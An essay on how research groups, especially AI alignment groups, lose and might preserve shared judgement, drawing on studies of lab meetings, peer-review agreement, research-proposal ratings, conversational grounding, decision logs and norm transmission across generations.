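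In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes using laboratory meetings to study how scientists reason. He spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, the first four months getting to know the people and their work. He then interviewed scientists about their hypotheses and plans before a meeting, recorded the meeting, and interviewed them again afterwards to see whether it had affected their thinking. He collected data on 19 research projects.

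Dunbar reports that questions and suggestions from colleagues often forced presenters to rethink their ideas. One of the discoveries he followed occurred during a meeting he was taping. The xcorr blog post *how real science labs work* (2014) quotes his finding that less experienced scientists were more willing to hold on to a hypothesis than experienced ones, and links it to the value of discussion in getting people to abandon bad ideas. Because Dunbar chose successful laboratories and did not compare them with weaker ones, his study can show that criticism changed minds but not how much the meetings contributed to the laboratories' success.

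He also counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. In one analogy, a scientist compared the Ebola and herpes viruses to explain why Ebola was the better organism for studying a particular question. This resembles Kuhn's account of exemplars, except that the scientists were using a known case to decide what to do next. A listener who knew little about herpes would have heard the conclusion but been unable to judge it.

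Dunbar found that scientists often could not remember how one of their own concepts had developed. The meetings gave a fuller and more accurate record than interviews, laboratory notebooks or papers did. If a closed group taped its meetings, a newcomer may therefore be able to trace how its ideas developed. Interviewing former members five years later is less likely to make up for missing tapes.

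### What alignment researchers tell newcomers

Alignment researchers have written a good deal of advice on choosing projects. The AI Alignment Forum entry on research taste lists eight posts, including posts by Paul Christiano, best known for theoretical work, and Ethan Perez, who runs experiments on language models. The writers describe their own practice, so their advice is evidence of what experienced researchers think they do. Collins and Owen-Smith, by contrast, questioned or watched other people.

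Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI system safely and trying to tell a plausible story in which a system trained that way turns out badly misaligned. If he finds such a story, he revises or drops the proposal, often without running an experiment. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, puts more weight on getting experimental results quickly, for instance by trying an idea with prompts before training a model.

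A reader can learn from this what order to do things in, and that Christiano worries about failures that are merely plausible while Perez worries about slow feedback. She would know enough to start work the same afternoon. But to use Christiano's method she has to recognise a plausible story, and a beginner may accept a far-fetched one or overlook an obvious one. To use Perez's, she has to decide whether a disappointing quick test counts against the idea or only against the test. Another post on the list is titled *Touch reality as soon as possible*, and she would still have to work out how soon that is. The rules in Collins's table had a similar gap, because they named the right considerations but somebody with experience had to say where the limits were.

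The advice may also conflict when she applies it to a single project. Suppose the newcomer is deciding whether to resume work on the lie detector. Following Christiano, she imagines a capable model whose lies are so unlike the planted ones that the detector misses them. This seems plausible to her, so she should revise or abandon the project. Following Perez, she runs the old code on a recent model and gets 97 per cent within a day, which gives her some reason to continue. If she could show Christiano and Perez the detector, each could tell her what they would do next. From their posts alone, she can't tell which consideration should decide the matter, or which would have mattered more to the group that built the detector.

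## How far do researchers in one field agree in their judgements?

Christiano and Perez might give the newcomer opposite advice about the lie detector, and so might two members of the group that built it. If the group's six members would have disagreed about the 97 per cent, they had no shared opinion of it for an archive to preserve. How much shared judgement a group can lose therefore depends on how far its members agreed, which researchers have ways of measuring.

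### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same item. A raw percentage can mislead, because judges who accept few items will often agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each reject nine papers in ten at random. They will both reject 81 per cent of the papers and both accept 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent by chance.

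Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judges gave their verdicts at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is used for two judges and Fleiss' kappa for three or more.

For example, three colleagues separately decide whether each of five results is good enough to publish. All three accept one result and reject two others. On each of the last two, one colleague accepts and two reject. The colleagues form three pairs. All three pairs agree about a unanimous result, which scores 1, but only one pair agrees about a split result, which scores 1/3. The average over the five results is P = 11/15, or 0.733. The colleagues gave 5 acceptances and 10 rejections, so the agreement expected by chance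 is Pₑ = (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.556. Kappa is (0.733 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or about 0.40. The colleagues agreed in most pairings, but their agreement was only 40 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The measure needs a mixture of cases. For the ten physicists who all declined to study Clapham's article, the formula divides zero by zero.

### Journal reviewers and conference committees

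Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of agreement between journal reviewers, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average of 26 values of Cohen's kappa was only 0.17. Across another 44 coefficients, which measured how closely reviewers' scores matched, agreement accounted for an average of 23 or 34 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the statistical model. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, which suggests that some of the higher figures are due to chance in small samples.

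Reviewers may share standards and still often disagree. An editor may send a paper to a statistician and to a specialist in its subject because they will notice different faults. Authors may also hold back their worst work, which leaves reviewers with closer decisions.

Machine learning has better evidence, because conference organisers have tested their own peer review. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43, or 26 per cent.

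The organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. This time the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1 per cent. Kappa is about a third in both years. In 2021, 118 of the papers counted as agreements only because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews, so that year's kappa slightly overstates agreement. Without those papers, it falls to about 0.31.

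In 2021, one NeurIPS committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted, while 15 per cent of rejected papers would have been accepted on a second attempt. This difference arises mostly because NeurIPS rejects about three papers in four, not because reviewers recognise bad work better than good work. The committees agreed less about the most admired papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common. That was 8 per cent better than chance, compared with 35 per cent for ordinary acceptances.

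Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores attracted more citations. We would expect the correlation to be somewhat weaker for accepted papers because their scores vary less, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Still, both findings fit the idea that machine learning researchers agree more about which papers are poor than about which are excellent.

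When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee chairs how the other committee had reviewed a disputed paper, the chairs called it a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48 per cent of responses. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent and thought the other committee was right in 7 per cent. Some disputes arose because only one committee had found a flaw, such as an incorrect proof. In others, experts disagreed about how much a contribution was worth.

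### Ten alignment researchers and 135 proposals

Conference reviewers judge finished papers, but the newcomer needs to know which project to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied that decision in alignment research. To test whether language models can judge research proposals, they needed human verdicts for comparison.

They used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from working backwards from real proposals for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Ten alignment researchers from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research centre, then judged the proposals. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience.

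Four researchers judged each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the work of an experienced full-time researcher) and rating their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed the same 15 proposals for an hour. After the discussion, each researcher revised their own scores.

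Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the same discussion. Random preferences would agree 50 per cent of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion (comparisons) | Agreement after discussion (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
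| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| Any | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. After discussion, those who were strongly confident agreed with the other pair 68 per cent of the time (a kappa of about 0.36), which is close to the NeurIPS result. But across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53 to 49 per cent.

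Perhaps it helped people work out which of their opinions to trust. A researcher who found that she could not defend a preference might have kept it but become less confident in it. That would make the remaining strong opinions more reliable and the weaker ones less reliable. The table fits that explanation, but it would also fit an improvement in the confident judgements themselves. The rise from 59 to 68 per cent could also be due to chance, since each figure is based on fewer than 80 comparisons.

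The NeurIPS reviewers' discussions had a similarly small effect on agreement between committees. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores for a paper was 0.575 before the reviewers saw the authors' replies and discussed the paper, and 0.586 afterwards. In both studies, these figures measure agreement between separate groups, so they do not show whether the people within each group came to agree with one another.

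Baig and colleagues recorded the pair discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The largest group, 23 per cent, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Another 21 per cent came from giving different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. In 17 per cent, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, somebody did not know about earlier work. Confusing text accounted for 6 per cent, doubts about how far a proposal should answer its question for 5 per cent, and other reasons for the remaining 19 per cent.

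In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether methods of breaking a model's safety training leave detectable traces, because it was the simplest first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. They came to understand each other's reasons but kept their rankings. A record of that conversation would preserve both judgements quite well, but a newcomer could not learn from it which one to adopt.

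### How to get 77 per cent

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and had scored at least two points apart. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time.

The 77 per cent figure is approximate. Most pairs join proposals written for different questions, and often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both, so the scores being compared could come from two different people. Baig and colleagues get 83 per cent when they use only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. If they instead leave out the four proposals that appear most often, the figure drops to about 70 per cent.

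The filtering matters more than the exact percentage. Baig and colleagues chose their filtering rules partly because those rules raised agreement in the same small dataset, so new proposals might give a lower figure. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences and another supplied 27. The 77 per cent figure shows that alignment researchers can agree about proposals when one of them has a firm and strong preference, but not that they agree about most of the choices they face.

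Baig and colleagues then asked 19 language models, released between October 2025 and July 2026, to predict the preferences. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, and the worst 41 per cent. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers also had a slight advantage over the models because they had discussed the proposals with a partner.

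Some of the models' errors arose because, when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models considered how well each one answered it, which judges had been told not to worry about. Fable 5 was right about 69 per cent of pairs from different questions but only 31 per cent of pairs from the same question. When the question was hidden, its accuracy on the same-question pairs rose to 47 per cent, though there were only 18 of these pairs.

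Adding examples of the researchers' scores and comments to the scoring instructions raised one model, Kimi K3, from 59 to 66 per cent, but lowered another, Opus 5, from 51 to 41. In their written explanations, the models often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. A model given the closed group's chat messages might likewise learn that the members disliked planted lies without learning when they would have made an exception.

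### Is there a shared judgement to lose?

The 53 per cent figure may understate how much judgement alignment researchers have in common. Six minutes is a short time to assess a research proposal, and some researchers were judging work outside their own speciality. An automatic filter had already selected the proposals, keeping three out of 80 candidates for each question, so there may have been little difference in quality to detect. About a third of the classified disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or not knowing about earlier work, which more time and a good reading list could reduce.

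The way MATS selects its fellows also hints at a common standard. In 2026, many applicants took a test of research taste, and separate mentors then ranked the candidates they wanted. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47 per cent of those in the test's top category and 12 per cent of those in the lowest. This is only indirect evidence, because the test was a weak predictor overall and mentors had other reasons for their choices.

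A second possibility is that researchers share standards, but each verdict contains so much personal opinion and error that the standards show up only in an average. The NeurIPS scores give this some support. If individual reviewers' scores have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent, the average scores of two panels of k reviewers should have a correlation of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The correlation was 0.575 for panels of about three reviewers, which implies an r of about 0.31. By the same formula, the correlation for panels of ten would be 0.82.

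Models trained on publication decisions depend on averages of this kind. Such averages are less useful to the newcomer, because six people can give only a few verdicts on any one result. When Baig and colleagues averaged the scores that discussion partners had given before they talked, agreement with the other pair did not improve, going from 59 to 57 per cent. If the six researchers distrusted a kind of result that everyone else in the field accepted, their opinion would also look like error in a field-wide average and largely disappear from it.

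Researchers may also agree within a group but not across a field. The loss of a group would be most serious in that case, because outsiders could not replace its judgement. TASTE can't test this because its ten researchers were not one long-standing group, and neither are most sets of journal reviewers or conference committees.

The raters in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) come closer to such a group. The dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, where nobody can look up the right answer. Six people, most of them working on the project together, rated the critiques using detailed written instructions. For instance, three of them scored one mistaken objection to an argument about morality 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, and a better objection to the same argument 0.95, 1 and 1.

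In another example, four raters scored a critique of a voting system between 0.27 and 0.35 overall, but between 0.55 and 0.94 for strength. So people may reach similar verdicts while assessing the parts differently, as Turner would expect. These examples illustrate the dataset but can't show how often the raters agreed. One person rated 946 of the critiques, while the other five rated far fewer. Where they did agree, it could have been because the instructions were detailed or the question was narrow, and not because of the raters' shared history. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can judge an argument in its context more easily than the conclusion it supports. If so, a group might agree about a flaw in the detector experiment but disagree about whether to continue the project.

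Researchers who work together don't always agree. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when the NeurIPS organisers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed on the papers' relative merits about a third of the time, compared with half the time if the rankings had been random. Co-authors are not always close colleagues, but they know the work better than any reviewer.

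A group could test whether its judgement is distinctive by extending the trial suggested earlier, in which members privately judge twenty unfamiliar results. Some outsiders with similar training would judge the same results, and the group would compare the kappa among members with the kappa between members and outsiders. If members agreed with one another no more than they agreed with the outsiders, the group would have little distinctive judgement to lose, at least about results like those. If they agreed with one another much more, the group would have distinctive judgement worth trying to preserve, though its members might share a mistake.

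The newcomer can't run this trial because the group is gone. She also can't safely use transcripts of its meetings to estimate how much its members agreed. In the moth laboratory, for example, Caitlin switched to cobalt after the director objected to her method, but a reader of the transcript could not tell whether he had persuaded her or she had just given in.

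## What do archives and transcripts leave out, and which gaps could better records fill?

If somebody had asked Caitlin that evening why she switched to cobalt, one sentence in the minutes would have told later readers the reason. Other gaps in a group's record are harder to fill, and they arise in at least seven ways. Members leave something unsaid because everyone knows it, or they say it where nobody is taking notes. They write it in shorthand that outsiders can't read. They keep a verdict but lose its reasons and the alternatives they rejected, or they keep a rule without the skill of applying it. They change a standard but leave the old one in the files. They hold back opinions when they know they are being recorded.

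### Seven gaps in one meeting

All seven gaps could appear within a few minutes of a meeting between the six researchers with the lie detector. The table shows an invented exchange from one such meeting. A newcomer reading the transcript would find everything in the first column but nothing in the second.

| In the transcript (invented) | What a later reader lacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna says the detector caught 94 per cent of the lies in the new test set. | She wrote the test set in an afternoon, just to check that the code ran. All six know this. | Never said, because everyone present knew it |
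| Lev says he and Hanna went through the options over lunch, and Hanna agrees. | The whole of the lunch conversation | Said but not recorded |
| Tobias says it looks "like March again", and two people laugh. | In March, the detector turned out to be responding to the length of an answer. | Recorded in shorthand |
| Grace says the training method gets the computing time from now on. | Her reasons, and the fact that they nearly chose a cheaper version of the detector | A verdict without its reasons or the rejected alternatives |
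| Tobias reminds everyone never to report a headline figure without a decent control. | How to tell a decent control from a poor one | A rule without the skill of applying it |
| Lev asks how many repeat runs they need, and Grace says three. | By autumn the group wanted ten, and nobody corrected the old minutes. | A standard that later changed |
| Grace calls a rival laboratory's data "a useful contribution". | Their funder receives the transcripts. In the corridor, Grace says the data are worthless. | Candour lost because of the recording |

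Hanna's figure and Grace's compliment are the most likely to mislead, because neither looks incomplete. A reader who sees "like March again" knows she is missing something and can search the files for March, but the 94 per cent comes with a test set that has a file name, so she has no reason to suspect the number or the test set.

### Hearing every word

People leave much unsaid because they are talking to particular listeners. Clark and Murphy (1982) argue in *Audience design in meaning and reference* that a speaker designs each utterance for those listeners, who rely on that fact to work out what it means. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use "grounding" for the process by which people establish that they have understood one another. In their example, Alan mentions "my dogs" to Barbara, and the two must come to share the belief that he means his feet, but a transcript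 would contain only the word "dogs".

*Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (Schober and Clark, 1989) measured how much people miss when they can listen but can't take part. Over several rounds, one person described picture cards for a partner to match. Overhearers heard every word and tried to match the same cards, but could not ask questions or say they were lost.

According to *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the partners matched the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who listened from the start got about 80 per cent right in the first round and about 90 per cent by the fourth. Those who began listening at the third round got between 68 and 73 per cent right, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

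A confused partner can say so, and the pair will keep talking until both are satisfied. An overhearer may understand a description early and have to wait, understand it late and fall behind, or never understand it and pick the wrong card. Listeners who join late also have to follow short names that the pair have already agreed on. In such experiments, a speaker may start with a whole sentence about a figure who seems to be ice skating with both arms out in front, and end with "the ice skater". In Wang and colleagues' transcripts of ten pairs of students matching pictures of dogs and baskets, the pairs used about half as many words in the second round as in the first.

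Overhearers still understood most of what they heard, so the newcomer can expect to learn a good deal from transcripts. The exact percentages probably don't apply to her, because Schober and Clark's overhearers had the cards in front of them and every description had one correct answer. The newcomer may not have the graph that Tobias was looking at, and "like March again" could refer to many things. She has months to reread the files, but the late listeners could replay the recording and still did worse than those who had listened from the start.

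That result gives her a reason to read the meetings in order. If she goes straight to the month when the group dropped the detector, or a retrieval system gives her three passages from the fourth year, she is in the same position as the late listener. The result also gives groups a reason to keep records of their dull early meetings, in which members are still explaining their terms to one another.

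Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) distinguished side participants, who belong to a conversation even when they say nothing, from bystanders. Silent side participants came to share the speakers' common ground, but bystanders who heard the same talk and saw the same figures did not. So a recruit who sits quietly through meetings may learn more than one who watches recordings of them, perhaps because speakers take some care that everyone at the table can follow.

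Training a language model on recorded dialogue also puts it in the position of an overhearer, as *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) points out. The speakers made themselves clear enough for each other by relying on what they already shared, and an outsider can only guess at what they left unsaid.

Wang and colleagues tested seven models as overhearers by giving them the students' transcripts and the pictures. The students had matched every card correctly in every round. The three strongest models averaged between 46 and 77 per cent accuracy, depending on the round and the pictures, and no model improved consistently as it read more rounds from the same pair. The models' answers also varied with the order in which the pictures appeared, so some of the errors probably came from misreading the pictures rather than failing to follow the conversation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025,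 and newer ones may well do better.

### Verdicts, rules and dates

Grace's decision about the computing time is a decision trace, a stored verdict without its full reasons. Even a reader who guessed the reasons correctly would not know that a version of the detector needed less computing time, because nobody mentioned it in the meeting. Five years later, the detector might be the best project in the archive. If the group rejected it only because the models at the time were too weak, the newcomer could try it on a current model within a week.

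Tobias's rule about controls has a different problem. The group probably said "a decent control" both before and after March, but after March the control also had to include honest answers that matched the dishonest ones in length. A later failure might have added a requirement about tone or vocabulary. The members' understanding of the phrase grew with each mistake, as Kuhn's account of exemplars would predict. A newcomer who follows the rule as written could include a control that the group would have found obviously inadequate.

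When a group changes a standard, the record can contain more discussion of the old standard than of the new one. Suppose the six argued for weeks about whether three repeat runs were enough, and then a bad result convinced all of them that they needed ten. Once they agreed, they had little reason to mention the number again. A reader who took the most common figure in the transcripts as the group's standard would pick three, which the group had abandoned.

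### What people keep off the record, and what archivists keep

People who know that others are listening can choose their words accordingly. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark mention experiments in which partners tried to hide what they were referring to from overhearers. Overhearers in such experiments can often still work out the reference, but a researcher who wants to hide an opinion can also say nothing.

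Owen-Smith's work in the moth laboratory suggests that an observer doesn't always silence people. The director called another scientist too flamboyant with his methods while Owen-Smith, a sociologist, was taking notes. But the members of the laboratory knew Owen-Smith, whereas a recording may reach people the speakers have never met. If Grace knows that the funder gets the transcripts, she has a reason to be polite about a laboratory that the funder also supports. Hearing her private contempt for that laboratory's data would have saved the newcomer months of work, but people are likely to withhold such opinions in a recorded meeting.

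Archivists have struggled with scientists' papers for decades, largely because there are so many. In *Citation Patterns and Documentation for the History of Science*, Elliott contrasted the published record, which librarians look after, with the constant flow of unpublished letters, reports, notebooks and computer records. He thought managing the unpublished material was just as pressing a problem, and complained that archivists had no visible research effort devoted to it.

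In 1985, Joan Haas, Helen Samuels and Barbara Simmons published *Appraising the Records of Modern Science and Technology*, a guide to help archivists with appraisal, or deciding which records to keep. In *Reappraising "Appraising the Records of Modern Science and Technology"*, Anderson, Ilieva and Steele describe the guide as much needed at a time when the records of postwar science were growing exponentially. The guide built on decades of earlier work, including the report of a joint committee on the archives of science and technology.

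A small alignment group has less need to be selective than an archivist short of shelf space, since thousands of chat messages take up very little storage. It would do well to keep even rough notes on abandoned ideas, which the archivist might throw away.

A dispute about the guide is more useful to the newcomer. Brien Brothman, reviewing it for the journal *Archivaria*, objected that it dealt with the records of individual scientists and engineers and left out those of government agencies, foundations and scientific societies. Haas, Samuels and Simmons replied in a letter, *Review of Appraising the Records of Modern Science and Technology*. Whether or not the guide should have covered those records, Brothman's objection suggests looking there too. If the detector project ended because a grant reviewer disliked it, the explanation may be in the funder's files and not in the group's.

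### Matching remedies to gaps

A group that expects to close, or just to lose members, can fill many of these gaps while people are still there to ask.

| Gap | Remedy | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never said | Regular questions from a visitor who doesn't share the background | Anything the visitor doesn't think to ask about |
| Said but not recorded | A short note after any conversation that changes a plan | Conversations whose importance nobody noticed |
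| Shorthand | A glossary that links each phrase to the episode behind it | How far members would have stretched the comparison |
| Verdict without reasons | A decision log and a file of rejected ideas | Reasons that the members misunderstood themselves |
| Rule without skill | Ranked examples, including close calls | Cases unlike any of the examples |
| Changed standard | A date on each standard, and a note of what replaced it | Slow changes that nobody noticed |
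| Lost candour | Private comments for release after an agreed delay | Opinions that people won't put in writing at all |

A decision log is a dated list of choices with the reasons for them. Grace might write that the group is stopping work on the detector because it has twice learned to spot something other than dishonesty, and that she is about 60 per cent confident in the decision. She would also mention the cheaper version and explain why the group passed over it. The most useful part for a newcomer might be her note on what would change her mind, such as a model that lies without anyone telling it to. The newcomer could then check whether that condition now holds without reconstructing the whole argument.

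Members should write such entries on the day. Dunbar found that scientists often can't remember how their own ideas developed. Once they know how a decision turned out, they may also describe it as wiser or more foolish than it looked at the time.

The confidence figure matters because not all verdicts deserve the same attention, and without it a newcomer can't tell which old verdicts were convictions and which were guesses. In Baig and colleagues' small trial of research proposals, outsiders agreed more often with the preferences that researchers held firmly after a discussion than with the ones they held weakly.

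The reasons in a log may be wrong even if the decisions are good. In Polanyi's example of the shock syllables, people responded correctly to a cue they could not identify, and researchers who do the same may write down a reason that played no part in the decision. The log should therefore link to the graph, draft or data the members were looking at. A reader could then check whether Grace's stated reasons fit her other decisions, and give those reasons less weight if they don't.

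A file of rejected ideas needs only a few lines per idea, but those lines should distinguish ideas that failed from ones the group couldn't afford or couldn't yet test. If someone records only that the cheaper detector "didn't work", a newcomer may leave it alone, even though it was only tried for two days on a weak model.

Ranked examples help readers understand rules. The members could rank twenty of their own results, from one they would publish at once to one they would throw away. The pairs near the dividing line are the most instructive, especially if they differ in only one respect. Suppose a detector result with a control for length falls just above the line, and a nearly identical result without that control falls just below it. A reader learns more about what Tobias means by "decent" from that pair than from another paragraph of explanation. She will learn even more if she ranks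 the results herself before seeing the members' ranking.

Disagreements are easy to record if members write down their opinions before the discussion. Afterwards, those on the losing side should note whether they have changed their minds or are just going along with the decision. This would have cleared up the question about Caitlin. It also prevents readers from mistaking the most senior member's opinion for that of all six.

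A visitor can draw out what members never say to one another. Isaacs and Clark (1987), in *References in conversations between experts and novices*, had pairs of people arrange pictures of New York landmarks. Those who knew the city used fewer proper names when their partner did not know it, so speakers do adjust when they notice that a listener lacks background. A group could invite a researcher from a neighbouring field to one meeting a month and record that meeting with particular care, since members would have to explain background such as where the test set came from.

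All of this takes time away from research, and members will soon stop keeping a log if every small choice takes ten minutes to record. A reasonable compromise is to write an entry only when a plan changes or when members still disagree at the end of a discussion. The case for such logs also rests more on reasoning than on experiment. A proper test would be to give some newcomers an ordinary archive and others an archive with a decision log, then compare both groups' judgements of new results with those of the original members.

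### Language models as interviewers

A language model could do some of this questioning. It could read the week's transcript, notice that Hanna never said where her test set came from, and ask her that afternoon. It would also be cheap enough to use every week, and members might not mind explaining obvious things to it.

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built a model that interviews a company's employees in order to write a full description of a data table. It starts with only the names of the table and its columns. It asks an employee a question, updates its description, scores it out of ten, and decides whether to continue or talk to somebody else.

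Zuin and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to run 864 simulations of companies with 20, 75 or 200 employees. In each company, one employee started with all the facts about the table. The facts then spread to colleagues like an infection that becomes less contagious over time, so many employees knew some of the facts but few knew them all.

The interviewer achieved what Zuin and colleagues call full-knowledge recall in 820 of the 864 runs (94.9 per cent), meaning only that its final description mentioned every column in the table. A model that compared the descriptions with the originals gave them an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The interviewer's average rating of its own work fell from 7.43 to 6.75 out of 10 when it could see the original.

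The interviewer often produced a good description without speaking to the employee who had known everything. In the companies with 200 employees, it reached that person in only 14 per cent of runs, and across all the simulations, doing so had almost no correlation with how faithful the description was. If real people behave similarly, then even after a group has scattered, a newcomer might be able to piece together what happened in March from three former members who each remember part of it.

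The simulation has little bearing on knowledge that people can't put into words. Zuin and colleagues gave each simulated employee its knowledge as written text, so each could in principle have said everything it knew. The interviewer recovered relational knowledge in Collins's sense. Zuin and colleagues say they have begun using the system with real employees at Kunumi, the company where they work, and that early results show better documentation, but they give no figures.

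In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer how expert mathematics tutors decided what to say, working from the tutors' replies without interviews. They gave the model 320 cases, each containing a recorded conversation between a tutor and a young pupil that ended with the pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply to the mistake, and an expert's reply. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors about the same task and turned their answers into a three-step guide, so Cho and colleagues could compare the model's inferences with experts' own accounts.

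Participants with no experience of tutoring mathematics received different guides, and each was asked to reply to five new mistakes. After exclusions, 456 remained. GPT-4o scored every reply out of ten for usefulness and for caring.

| Guide that the novices received | Average distance below the experts' score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by the model without seeing any tutoring | 0.48 |
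| Written by the model from the tutoring cases, in exactly three steps | 0.46 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the model from the tutoring cases, in any form | −0.09 |

Novices with the model's guide scored about as well as the experts, and half a point higher than novices with the interview guide. About four fifths of that half point came from the scores for caring. The rest came from usefulness, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The model's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. The interview guide mentioned encouragement only as one option in a long list. The experts evidently knew that encouragement mattered, but they may have given it little prominence because they did it without thinking, much as Hanna's colleagues never mentioned where her test set came from.

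The scores call for some caution because GPT-4o may have rated novices higher when their replies resembled its own. In a separate test, it wrote replies using the guide it had drawn from the tutoring cases, then scored them about 0.7 points higher than the experts' replies. Cho and colleagues checked the scoring criteria with eight human tutors, whose ratings agreed fairly well with one another, but did not measure whether any pupil learned more.

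A model also has fewer examples of research judgement to learn from. Tutors make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, and each case is only a few lines long. A research group of six may make a few dozen important decisions in four years, each of which depends on a draft, a graph and a long argument. The study still gives groups some reason to save first attempts together with the corrections that followed, because the model's guide worked better when the model could compare what novices and experts had said about the same mistake.

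A group could combine the two methods while its members are still together by having the model look for inconsistencies in their decisions and ask about them. It might tell Tobias that he demanded a control for length in three of the last four experiments, and ask why he didn't in the fourth. He may not know, but he is more likely to give a useful answer than if he were asked to explain his taste.

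### What no remedy reaches

Some useful habits go unnoticed. The laser builders who copied the short lead could not have recorded it in a log, because they did not know that it mattered. Raw material can preserve some of these details. A photograph of the apparatus would have shown the lead, and a complete code repository may preserve a setting that made an experiment work, though a later reader would still have to discover which of several hundred settings it was.

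A group also can't record a judgement it never made. Ranked examples help with cases that resemble them, but the newcomer has run the detector on a model that did not exist when the group closed. The members might have disagreed about her result, changed their minds during the discussion, and revised their standard for controls afterwards. No record can include their reaction to her mistakes either. She may misread a ranked example in a way none of them imagined, and a colleague would have noticed as soon as she described her next experiment.

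Even an unusually good decision log would leave the newcomer to judge whether an entry applies to her case. Grace wrote that the group should return to the detector if a model ever lies without anyone telling it to. The newcomer's model gives evasive answers about its own errors, and she has to decide whether that counts. Grace might not have known either until she had spent an hour arguing about it with Tobias.

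## What has happened when members left and others took up the work?

If Grace had left the group while Tobias stayed, he could have told her replacement how she used to argue about evasive answers, and the replacement could later have told someone else. Many research groups replace their members this way, one at a time, without noticing a break. Psychologists have imitated the process by giving a small group a standard and then replacing its members until none of the original ones remain. In harder cases from history, the people who knew the work grew old, changed jobs or belonged to a rival country.

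### Replacing one member at a time

In *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture*, Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used an optical illusion in which a small, fixed light in a dark room appears to move. Viewers can only guess how far. People whom nobody had influenced settled on about 4 inches, so the experimenters planted confederates who posed as ordinary participants and announced guesses of 15 or 16 inches.

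They tried groups of two to four people, including one to three confederates. In the arrangement most favourable to the false standard, three confederates sat with one real participant. After each round of guessing, which they called a generation, one confederate left and a new participant took the empty seat. By the fourth generation, everybody was guessing sincerely. The real participants then left in turn, and new ones replaced them.

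Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that significant evidence of the standard remained for only about four or five generations after the last confederate had left. Guesses then tended to return to those of the control groups. Starting with more confederates made little clear difference.

In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif quote Jacobs and Campbell's explanation of the decline. Each newcomer guessed slightly lower than the people he was learning from, then became one of the people the next newcomer learned from, so the standard could disappear without anybody deciding to reject it.

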